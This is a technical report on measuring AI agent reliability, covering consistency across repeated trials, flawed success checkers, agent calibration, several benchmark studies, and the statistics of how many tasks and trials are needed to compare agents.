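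The comparison is harder to sustain when calculating a failure rate. Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a given period under given conditions. To use this definition, they need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will work in. Rabanser and colleagues admit that all three are unclear for agents. For example, an agent may pay the right refund after skipping a security check, passengers can write anything they like, and the software around the agent keeps changing.

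Companies also rarely record how much work their agents do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that without this information, a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate. Three wrong refunds are a 1% error rate if the agent handled 300 requests, but one in a million if it handled three million. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects more broadly to borrowing methods from hardware. Engineers know what a mechanical part should do and how long it usually lasts, but they don't have equivalent information for a language model. A system can also be unsafe even if each of its components is reliable.

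In reply, Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as a provisional way to compare agents while a formal theory develops. They note that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects, before it had mature mathematical models. Repeated trials supply limited versions of the missing information. The success criterion defines failure, the set of tasks stands in for the demands, and restoring the environment keeps the conditions fixed. The engineering definition therefore fits an agent fairly well during a test, but much less well once real passengers write to it.

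### A faulty success criterion

Suppose the airline's policy requires the agent to verify each passenger's identity, but the checker compares only the final databases. The agent refunds the correct amount in 90% of trials but skips the identity check in half of those, so it succeeds in 45% of trials. Ten trials will probably give a pass rate near 90%, and ten thousand will give one very close to it. The extra trials reduce random error, but they also make the airline more confident in a pass rate that is twice the true success rate.

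Yao and colleagues acknowledge in *τ-bench* that an agent can pass even if it processes a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy. They accepted this risk to keep the check fast and objective.

Researchers who study this problem use a term from psychology, construct validity. It means how well a score supports claims about what a test is supposed to measure. For example, a test of only refund requests would be weak evidence of how well an agent handles customer service in general, even if the test's checker never made a mistake. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be misleading, and offers a checklist for test designers.

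Errors in the criterion can also distort other measures of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without *τ-bench*'s faulty airline tasks. With the faulty tasks removed, agents looked much better at judging their own success. On the faulty tasks, an agent that gave the right answer with high confidence could be marked wrong and therefore look overconfident.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes a more hopeful argument. Testers want to know about an ability, and a single test is only one way to estimate it. If many tests measure the same ability, their individual faults may average out, and psychologists have formal models for combining such results. This works only for faults that differ from test to test. If every customer-service test compares only databases, they will all miss the skipped identity check.

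### The agent's own judgement

For a lot of work, such as summarising a contract or investigating a complaint, no database holds the right answer to check the agent's output against. A company that reviews everything by hand loses much of the benefit of using an agent. But the agent, or another copy of the same model, can always estimate whether the work is correct.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, explain how a company could use these estimates to accept work with a high estimate automatically and send the rest to a person. In their experiments with software repairs, asking a model to review a proposed change cost an average of $0.23, or $0.52 when they told it to look for bugs.

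An agent's confidence estimates can be useful even if the percentages are wrong. An agent might report 95% confidence on the tasks it completes correctly and 85% on the tasks it fails, when its true success rate is 60%. Its calibration is poor, but its discrimination is excellent because its confidence is always higher on successes than on failures. A company could therefore accept every result above 90% and review the rest. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the company automates the half of its tasks where the agent is most confident.

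Kaddour's team build on work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Predicting the result of a long task is harder because that result depends on many actions as well as on what the model knows. Developers can also train models to make better estimates. Kaddour's team cite Damani and colleagues (2025), who added a reward for calibration to a model's training.

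The Brier score is one suitable training penalty. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Always stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30, and always stating 50% gives 0.25. Stating the true success rate gives the lowest average penalty, so training against this penalty favours honest estimates.

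Kaddour's team found overconfidence in every model they tested, while Kirgis reports that some newer models underrate themselves on web searches. An agent that checks its own work may also repeat its original mistake. If it wrongly believes that the 24-hour refund period has passed, it may refuse the refund and then approve its own refusal for the same reason. A second copy of the model may well share the misunderstanding.

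### Combining the approaches

Retries suit work in which someone can reject a bad attempt before it does harm, and succeeding every time matters more where nobody can. But the checker limits what retries can achieve. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that models solved more problems as they made more attempts, but that common ways of choosing an answer without an automatic checker stopped improving after about 100 attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits accuracy. Suppose an agent is right in 20% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the checker accepts 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones on average. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, that answer is right 20 times out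 of 24, or 83% of the time. Allowing more attempts can't raise this figure. An agent that is right 90% of the time would do better on its first attempt, and a checker that accepted only 1% of wrong answers would raise the weaker agent's figure to 96%.

Repeated attempts can also produce consistency if developers build them into each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in a version that takes more than a million moves. An agent that gets 1% of moves wrong would typically fail after about a hundred. The researchers split the puzzle into minimal subtasks and had agents vote on each one to correct errors. In a simplified version of this system, with nine independent votes per move and each vote wrong 1% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 12 times in a billion moves,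 and the system would complete a million moves without error about 99% of the time.

Voting only works this well under favourable conditions. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that agents make errors independently, that each is right more than half the time, and that those that err don't all give the same wrong answer. If the airline's policy is ambiguous and the model always misreads it the same way, all nine copies will choose the same wrong refund. A conversation with a passenger is also much harder to divide into tiny, well-defined steps than a puzzle.

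In the same scheme, the tester can treat an agent's self-assessment as another checker, but has to measure its error rate. The airline could compare the agent's estimates with database checks on refund requests, then use the estimates to decide which complaints need human review. This assumes that the agent judges its handling of complaints about as well as its handling of refunds.

The main disagreement is over whether inconsistency will last. Cotra expects better error correction to remove much of it, while Rabanser and colleagues expect it to persist unless developers target it, so it matters whether more capable agents are more consistent. To find out, testers need to know how many trials it takes to distinguish a real difference from luck. They also need to know whether their predefined criteria measure real success, since faulty criteria could favour the wrong agent. Where no criterion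 is available, they need to know how far an agent's own report can replace a test, and why the two often differ. A company that relies on any of these results also needs to know whether a pass rate will hold after the model, its tools or the outside world changes, and whether an agent that succeeds with simulated passengers will do as well with real ones.

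## Whether more capable agents are also more consistent

The first τ-bench results, from 2024, gave reason to doubt that an agent that can do a task will do it reliably. The GPT-4o agent mentioned earlier had a pass@1 of about 61% on online-shop tasks but a pass^8 of about 25%. If it passed a randomly chosen task once, it had only about a 41% chance of passing that task seven more times in a row.

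Models have become far more capable since then. Rabanser and colleagues repeated some of τ-bench's airline tasks with newer models and found moderate gains in reliability, but almost none on a second, more open-ended test. They conclude that reliability lags behind capability. But in their results the most accurate agents also give the most consistent outcomes, and part of the lag comes from how the researchers calculate their scores.

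### Fifteen models on two tests

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, came out in early 2024, and the newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 2026. The agents attempted the 26 airline tasks left after the faulty ones were removed, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires them to browse the web, read files and combine their findings over several steps. Within each test, every model used the same scaffold.

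Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. To vary the conditions, the researchers then had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five other ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered field names and data formats without changing their meaning. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Their overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency combines the outcome consistency score with measures of how much an agent's actions and costs vary between trials. Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. The team reports safety separately because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a disaster the other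 1% could still have a good average.

The following table gives the current scores of seven agents from Princeton's tracker, in order of accuracy. The best possible score on every reliability measure is 1.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
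| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 49.9% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years these models span, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Princeton reports that the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer service tasks are more structured and therefore easier to do the same way each time, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail.

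The agents varied from trial to trial in how they worked as well as in whether they passed. They tended to use the same kinds of action in each trial but in a different order. The 15 agents scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for similarity in the kinds of action they used and between 0.58 and 0.78 for similarity in the order. Some of this difference comes from the measures themselves, since two trials with the same actions in the same order necessarily contain the same kinds of action. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA, which makes it hard for a company to budget for an agent.

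Surprisingly, eight of the 15 agents lost essentially no accuracy when tools failed, but some lost up to a quarter of theirs when the instructions were reworded. This may be partly because a failed tool returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while nothing warns the agent that it has misread a reworded request. The agent least affected by rewording, with a score of 0.96, also had the lowest outcome consistency, at 0.55, so measuring only one of these could mislead a developer about the agent's reliability.

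Calibration has improved in recent models. To measure it, the researchers group trials by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its pass rate, and subtract the average difference from 1. The least accurate agent scored 0.36, which means its stated confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the best-calibrated agent.

Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the latest models do worse than older ones. The discrimination score is the probability that an agent gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The agent with 80.0% accuracy scores 0.54. Its average confidence could still be about right, but an airline that used its estimates to decide which refunds to review would do little better than choosing at random.

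Recent models also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to find these violations, so the counts depend on its judgement.

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often did not. Small models were frequently as consistent as large ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between trials because they have more possible ways of solving a task. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

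### How the scoring affects the lag

Accuracy and overall reliability have different scales, so a difference in how fast they rise can mean little. The tracker's least accurate agent already scores 0.92 for robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score. Even a perfect agent could score only 0.08 higher on robustness.

Accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80.0% between that agent and the most accurate one, and overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85. Consistency and robustness each improve by 0.05. Predictability improves by 0.38, which accounts for about four-fifths of the increase in overall reliability.

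But predictability partly measures accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain receives a penalty of 0 for each success and 1 for each failure, so its predictability score equals its accuracy. That score would rise as the agent passed more tasks, even if the agent never learned to recognise a failure. The agent with 80.0% accuracy has a predictability score of 0.81, but it would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% confidence every time.

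Equal weighting therefore combines a part that has little room to rise, which makes the lag look larger, with one that rises almost automatically, which makes it look smaller. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective.

Outcome consistency is lowest when passes and failures are evenly split, so an agent that improves from 20% to 50% accuracy may become less consistent and regain consistency only as its accuracy rises further. The tracker shows this pattern. The least accurate agent has a consistency score of 0.80, the ten agents with accuracies between 27% and 72% score from 0.55 to 0.73, and the four above 74% score from 0.81 to 0.87.

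Small models may therefore appear more consistent partly because they fail consistently. Some weak agents also have steady actions and costs, which contribute to their consistency. The agent with 27.6% accuracy has a combined consistency score of 0.76, almost the same as the most accurate agent's 0.77, even though its outcomes are much less consistent. An airline would gain little from an agent that takes the same steps and spends the same amount each time if it gets most refunds wrong.

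The temperature settings may also put some newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers couldn't choose a temperature for reasoning models, so they used the providers' default settings, while the other models ran at temperature 0. Some of the extra variation in reasoning models may therefore come from sampling, but these models were still more reliable overall.

All 15 models attempted the same tasks, so harder tasks can't explain the lag within this study. Differences in difficulty could still mislead someone who compares an old model's results on an old test with a new model's results on a harder one. GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, and for most models consistency either rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. The consistency formula can produce both patterns. A model that passes 90% of easy trials and 50% of hard ones will tend to be less consistent on the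 hard tasks. A model that passes 50% of easy trials and 10% of hard ones will tend to be more consistent on the hard tasks, because it usually fails them.

### Agents with the same pass rate

A fairer comparison looks at how far pass^k falls below pass@1 for agents with similar pass@1. Princeton's table doesn't list pass^k, but accuracy and outcome consistency are enough to calculate it for k = 2. The difference between pass@1 and pass^2 is the probability that an agent passes one trial of a task and fails the next, which is p(1 − p) averaged over tasks. Outcome consistency contains the same quantity, since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). With five trials per task, the observed p(1 − p) is too low by a fifth on average, and correcting for this gives

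pass^2 = pass@1 − 5/16 × (1 − outcome consistency)

The calculation assumes that both columns use the same trials and give the two tests the same weights.

The two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9% have a pass^2 of about 36% and 40%, respectively. A perfectly consistent agent with 50% accuracy would have a pass^2 of 50%, and one equally likely to pass every task would have 25%. The first agent is noticeably less dependable than the second even though their accuracies are almost identical, which supports Princeton's argument that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure. The three agents with accuracies from 79% to 80% differ less, with pass^2 between 73% and 75%.

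The largest possible gap between pass@1 and pass^2 depends on an agent's accuracy. It is 25 percentage points when pass@1 is 50%, but only 16 points when pass@1 is 80%. Agents with different accuracies can be compared by dividing each agent's gap by the largest gap possible at its accuracy. This ratio is between 25% and 36% for the four most accurate agents, with an average of 29%, and between 34% and 56% for the other eleven, with an average of 44%. The most accurate agents are therefore more consistent on average, even after adjusting for their higher pass rates.

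This result is based on only four strong agents. It also combines two tests, and an agent that does well on one and badly on the other will look more consistent by this measure than it is on either.

The computer-use study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provides a separate check. Their agents made three attempts at each task in OSWorld, a test in which an agent looks at a computer's screen and uses its programs. The table shows the results from before the researchers tried to improve consistency. The last column compares the difference between pass@1 and pass^3 with the largest difference possible at that pass@1.

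| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Gap as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 40% |
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 36% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 43% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 47% |

Here too, the more capable agents have smaller adjusted gaps, except that Kimi and Qwen are in reverse order. The comparison is imperfect because the models used different scaffolds and GPT-5 ran at a higher temperature than most of the others. Still, two studies with different tasks both suggest that more capable agents tend to be more consistent. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one of its three trials on nearly 39% of the tasks.

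### Causes of inconsistency in computer use

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of inconsistency by changing one part of the set-up at a time. They started with randomness in the model, running three smaller models at temperature 0 with software that kept the server's batch size from affecting the result. Thinking Machines Lab developed a similar fix. If random token choices were the main problem, all three models should have become more consistent.

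Removing the models' own randomness raised pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three trials, for two of the three models. OpenCUA's rose from 12.5% to 18.0% and UI-TARS's from 15.2% to 20.5%, but Qwen's fell from 22.2% to 16.6%, a drop of 20 tasks. All three models still had a pass^3 well below their pass@1. The remaining differences between trials presumably began in the environment, for example with a window that opened more slowly. Giving each agent the same written plan for every trial didn't eliminate the inconsistency either. It returned Qwen roughly to its original level and made little further difference for OpenCUA.

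The researchers also made cosmetic changes to the environment that left the task the same. These changes made Claude, the strongest of these agents, less reliable. Its pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's pass^3 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could have been chance, and Kimi's barely changed.

Unclear instructions had a larger effect. A request may have several reasonable interpretations when the checker accepts only one. An agent that interprets the request differently each time will then pass some trials and fail others, even if it carries out every version competently. The researchers used the checkers' code to rewrite the instructions so that they stated what success required but left out details that would make the task trivial.

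With the clearer instructions, GPT-5's pass@1 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and its pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude's pass^3 rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Kimi's pass^3 rose less, from 35.7% to 38.2%, and by less than its pass@1. Some of the original inconsistency therefore came from unclear instructions, and an agent that asked the right question before starting might have avoided it.

In another experiment, a second language model played a user who explained what was wrong after a failed attempt, and the agent could try up to five more times. GPT-5's pass^3 reached 63.2% with these explanations. When the agent learned only that it had failed, pass^3 was 55.7%, slightly lower than with clear instructions and no retries. For Kimi, retries with an explanation raised pass^3 from 35.7% to 63.4%. These results reflect help from a simulated user with access to the checker's requirements, whereas a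 real passenger may not notice a mistake until much later.

The agents also chose different plans in different trials, and some plans were more likely to work than others. To reduce this variation, the researchers gave each agent a plan drawn from its earlier attempts, including what had succeeded and what had repeatedly gone wrong. They started from the clarified instructions and refined the plan twice. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, then fell to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code, which made changes that weren't visible on the screen to the model reviewing its attempts.

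Across these experiments, six combinations of model and set-up had a pass@1 between 72% and 74%, and their pass^3 ranged from 63.2% to 67.3%. At this level, pass@1 predicts pass^3 fairly well, but two set-ups with similar pass@1 can still differ by about four percentage points in pass^3.

The changes that improved consistency usually improved pass@1 too, so it is difficult to treat consistency as a separate skill. An agent that understands what the user wants will pass more often and vary less, and calling this an improvement in only capability or only consistency would be arbitrary.

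### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, includes several of the strongest models available at the time, which Princeton's results don't cover. It measures how dependably 18 models answer easy questions. Each question tests a single skill, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

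Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam" has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same underlying logic. Under a measure called family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

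The researchers collected six answers to each question. Under the combinatorial formula for pass^k, one wrong answer among these 24 would lower the family's score from 100% to 33%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to that question, and only five of them leave out the wrong one.

The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once, but they averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, at 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest of the five, at 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

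Part of any large drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If every answer had the same independent 97.8% chance of being right, the model would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. Its actual score of 92.4% means its mistakes are concentrated in a few families, as agent A's were in two tasks.

The answer also depends heavily on how capability is defined. If it means solving a problem at least once, the models are almost equally capable. All 12 that Kelly and colleagues show in detail have a family pass@4 of at least 98.5%, but they differ widely in consistency, with family pass^4 ranging from 18.6% to 92.4%. If capability instead means being right on a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra is both the most capable model and the most consistent.

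The failure rate on this test is probably much higher than users would see on everyday questions, because of how its easy questions were chosen. An original question was included only if it produced at least one mistake when five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each answered it four times. If every model had a 5% chance of getting a question wrong, the 20 answers would include at least one mistake 64% of the time. If the chance were 1%, that would happen only 18% of the time. The procedure therefore favored questions that models get wrong now and then, which suits a test designed to find weaknesses.

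At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and Faisal gives their average accuracy on one attempt as 90.8%. The best models scored higher on a single attempt. Testing whether they are also more consistent than people would require the raters to answer the same families several times.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, yet visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Allowing models to reason for longer helped much less on these questions than on text, perhaps because a model that misreads a picture then reasons carefully from the wrong description. Greater general capability will not necessarily make a model consistent if its remaining errors come from one weak skill.

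These questions are not agent tasks, because each needs only one answer and the models could not use web search or code. Kelly's team chose this design so that the results would reflect the model rather than its tools or scaffold. The design therefore measures the consistency of the model, which is only one component of an agent. A refund agent can make a mistake in its first step and notice it in the third, or get every answer right and still fail because a tool returned old data.

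### Data that would settle the question

Existing studies mostly compare agents on a fixed set of tasks, and they give fairly good evidence that stronger agents are more consistent on those tasks. But companies tend to give stronger agents harder work. An airline whose agent has mastered simple refunds may next use it to rebook families whose connecting flights have been cancelled. For this decision, it matters whether a new agent is more consistent than an old one when the new agent's tasks are as difficult for it as the old agent's tasks were for the old one.

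A tester could find out by choosing a separate set of tasks for each agent from a large pool, so that every agent's pass@1 is about 80%, and then measuring pass^8 in new trials. The new trials are necessary because some tasks will have entered the sets through lucky or unlucky results in the first round. As with agents A and B, pass^8 could be anywhere from 17% to 80%. If Cotra is right that better error correction will largely solve the reliability problem, pass^8 should rise from one generation of models to the next. If consistency needs separate work, as Rabanser and colleagues expect, pass^8 should stay about the same until developers target consistency.

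The comparison would also need models of several sizes from the same developer, run with the same scaffold and, where possible, the same temperature. Otherwise a difference in consistency might come from the software or the settings. It should include many more strong agents than the four with accuracies above 74% on Princeton's tracker, and report results for customer service separately from those for open-ended research.

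Publishing the number of passes for each task would help more than any overall reliability score. Other researchers could then calculate pass^k for different values of k, leave out faulty tasks, and compare agents without accepting someone else's weighting. Evaluations would also need more trials per task. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task passes all five trials 59% of the time, so it would look perfectly consistent on the Princeton test more often than not.

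## How many trials a conclusion needs

Suppose the airline's current agent passes 70% of its trials and a new version passes 73%. The new version may be better, or the difference may be due to chance. The number of trials the airline needs to find out depends on how much scores vary, how small a difference it wants to detect, and whether it cares only about the tasks in its test or about passengers' requests in general.

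### Ten full runs of a coding test

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. They combined three models with two scaffolds and tested each of the six agents at two temperatures, the recommended one and 0. Each of these 12 configurations attempted every task ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

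Researchers usually publish the score from a single full run, meaning one trial of each of the 500 tasks. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature, with scores ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%.

The difference between the best and worst scores grows as a tester adds runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the noise. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and two identical agents each complete one full run, their scores will differ by at least two points about 35% of the time and by at least three points about 16% of the time. So a claimed gain of two or three points from single runs is weak evidence of improvement.

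The evidence for an improvement is weaker still if the developer tried several changes and reported the best. Suppose ten changes to an agent make no difference, and the developer tests each with one full run. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 2.3 points above the agent's true pass rate.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce this noise. The standard deviation was the same or higher for all six agents, although ten runs are too few to show that it really rose. Trajectories still typically diverged within their first 1%. The lower temperature also changed how well some agents performed. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with the simpler of the two scaffolds, nano-agent.

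In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller of Anthropic (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn random variation between trials into a fixed difference between tasks. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. Running more trials would average out the random variation at the original temperature, but it can't remove the fixed difference at temperature 0.

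A steady average can also hide a lot of variation on individual tasks. With R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so five trials gave mixed results on about 37% of the tasks. The scores of full runs still differed by only a few points, because lucky passes and unlucky failures largely cancel out over 500 tasks. The strongest agent, Devstral-2 with nano-agent, was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The largest gain from retries was 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

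### Variation between tasks and within them

All ten full runs used the same 500 tasks, so their spread shows only the effect of luck within tasks. A different set of tasks would also have given a different score. Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool and splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / N

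Here N is the number of tasks and K is the number of trials per task. The between-task variance measures how much the agent's true pass rate differs from task to task. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the true pass rate on each task. The square root of the total is the standard error, and an interval of about two standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true average in 95% of such tests.

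Suppose the airline has 100 tasks, and its agent passes half of them with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. Each task's pass probability is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, so the between-task variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The within-task variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17. The two variances add up to 0.21, so with one trial per task, the variance of the score is 0.21/100 and the standard error is 4.6 percentage points.

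| Trials per task | Standard error if the tasks are a sample | Standard error if only these tasks matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |

More trials reduce only the within-task variance, so the standard error in the middle column cannot fall below 2.0 points without more tasks. If the airline only wants to know how the agent performs on these 100 tasks, it can leave out the between-task variance, and enough trials will make the score as precise as the airline needs.

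*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls the average on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and the average over all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives a confidence interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

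The confidence interval can be much wider when a conclusion extends beyond the tasks tested. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search on the 26 hardest GAIA tasks, 64 times each. The agent passed 44.2% of the 1,664 trials. The 95% interval for similar tasks in general was 28% to 60%, because the test had so few tasks. For those 26 tasks alone, it would be roughly 43% to 46%.

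A common mistake is to treat every trial as independent evidence. The airline's test has five trials for each of 100 tasks. Dividing the variance of 0.21 by all 500 trials and taking the square root would give a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 2.7. Miller warns against pooling trials like this. Mustahsan's team recommend a formula that pools them, although the intervals they report are wide enough to have come from task averages.

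### When to add tasks and when to add trials

With a fixed number of trials, running more tasks usually gives a more precise average score than repeating the same ones. If the airline can run 500 trials, one trial of each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.0 points, five trials of 100 tasks give 2.7, and ten trials of 50 tasks give 3.4. Repeats are useful once the airline runs out of good tasks, since someone has to write and check each new one. Miller suggests adding trials until the within-task variance divided by K, the number of trials per task, is much smaller than the between-task variance. If an agent's pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two trials of each task reduce the variance of the score by a third compared with one trial, four reduce it by half, and more trials can never reduce it by more than two-thirds.

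This advice applies only to the average score, because measuring consistency requires repeating the same task. The airline might therefore run many tasks once or twice to estimate the average, then repeat a smaller random sample many times to measure consistency.

More tasks and more trials may not help a tester who wants to compare models apart from their scaffolds. In the coding study, Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with nano-agent but by half a point with R2E-Gym, the scaffold used in DeepSWE-preview's training. Ten more runs with either scaffold alone would not have shown how much the result depended on the scaffold.

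Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using nearly 30,000 trials from nine tests on Princeton's HAL leaderboard. For each test, they estimated how well the observed ranking would hold up on new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored from 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the scores for models by at most 0.10, because most tests used only two or three scaffolds. This is a problem for a researcher who claims that one model is better than another, but not for the airline, which plans to use one particular agent.

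### Comparing two agents

Two agents being compared should attempt the same tasks. The tester can then subtract one agent's pass rate from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error from these differences. This method, called a paired comparison, removes the effect of tasks that are hard or easy for both agents.

Suppose the airline's new agent is five points better on every task, so its pass rates are 0.95 and 0.55. With five trials per task, treating the two agents' scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 3.8 points for their difference, and pairing the scores by task reduces it to 2.5. With one trial per task, pairing only reduces it from 6.3 to 5.6, because most of the noise comes from chance variation between trials of the same task. Pairing also helps less when the agents are good at different things. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, in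 favourable cases, paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired comparison can.

If each agent has attempted each task only once, the tester can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan's team recommend. It ignores the tasks on which both agents passed or both failed, and asks whether the remaining tasks favour one agent by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is

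(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

where a is the number of tasks that only the new agent passed and b is the number that only the old one passed. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If a is 18 and b is 8 in a test of 100 tasks, the new agent leads by ten points, but the statistic is only 3.1. Even a ten-point lead could therefore be luck.

All these methods assume that the tasks are independent. The airline might instead write 20 refund scenarios and make five versions of each by changing names and dates. If the agent does equally well on all five versions of each scenario, the test effectively contains 20 tasks, and the lowest possible standard error in the earlier example rises from 2.0 points to 4.5. Miller recommends grouping related tasks into clusters and calculating a standard error that allows for the similarity within each cluster. On a reading test with many questions about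 each passage, this adjustment tripled the standard error.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

Power analysis tells a tester how large a test must be to detect a given difference. Power is the probability that the test will find a real difference of that size, and testers usually aim for 80%. Bjarnason's team calculate the number of full runs per agent as

runs = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / difference)²

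The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a five-point difference takes two runs of each agent, a three-point difference takes four, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

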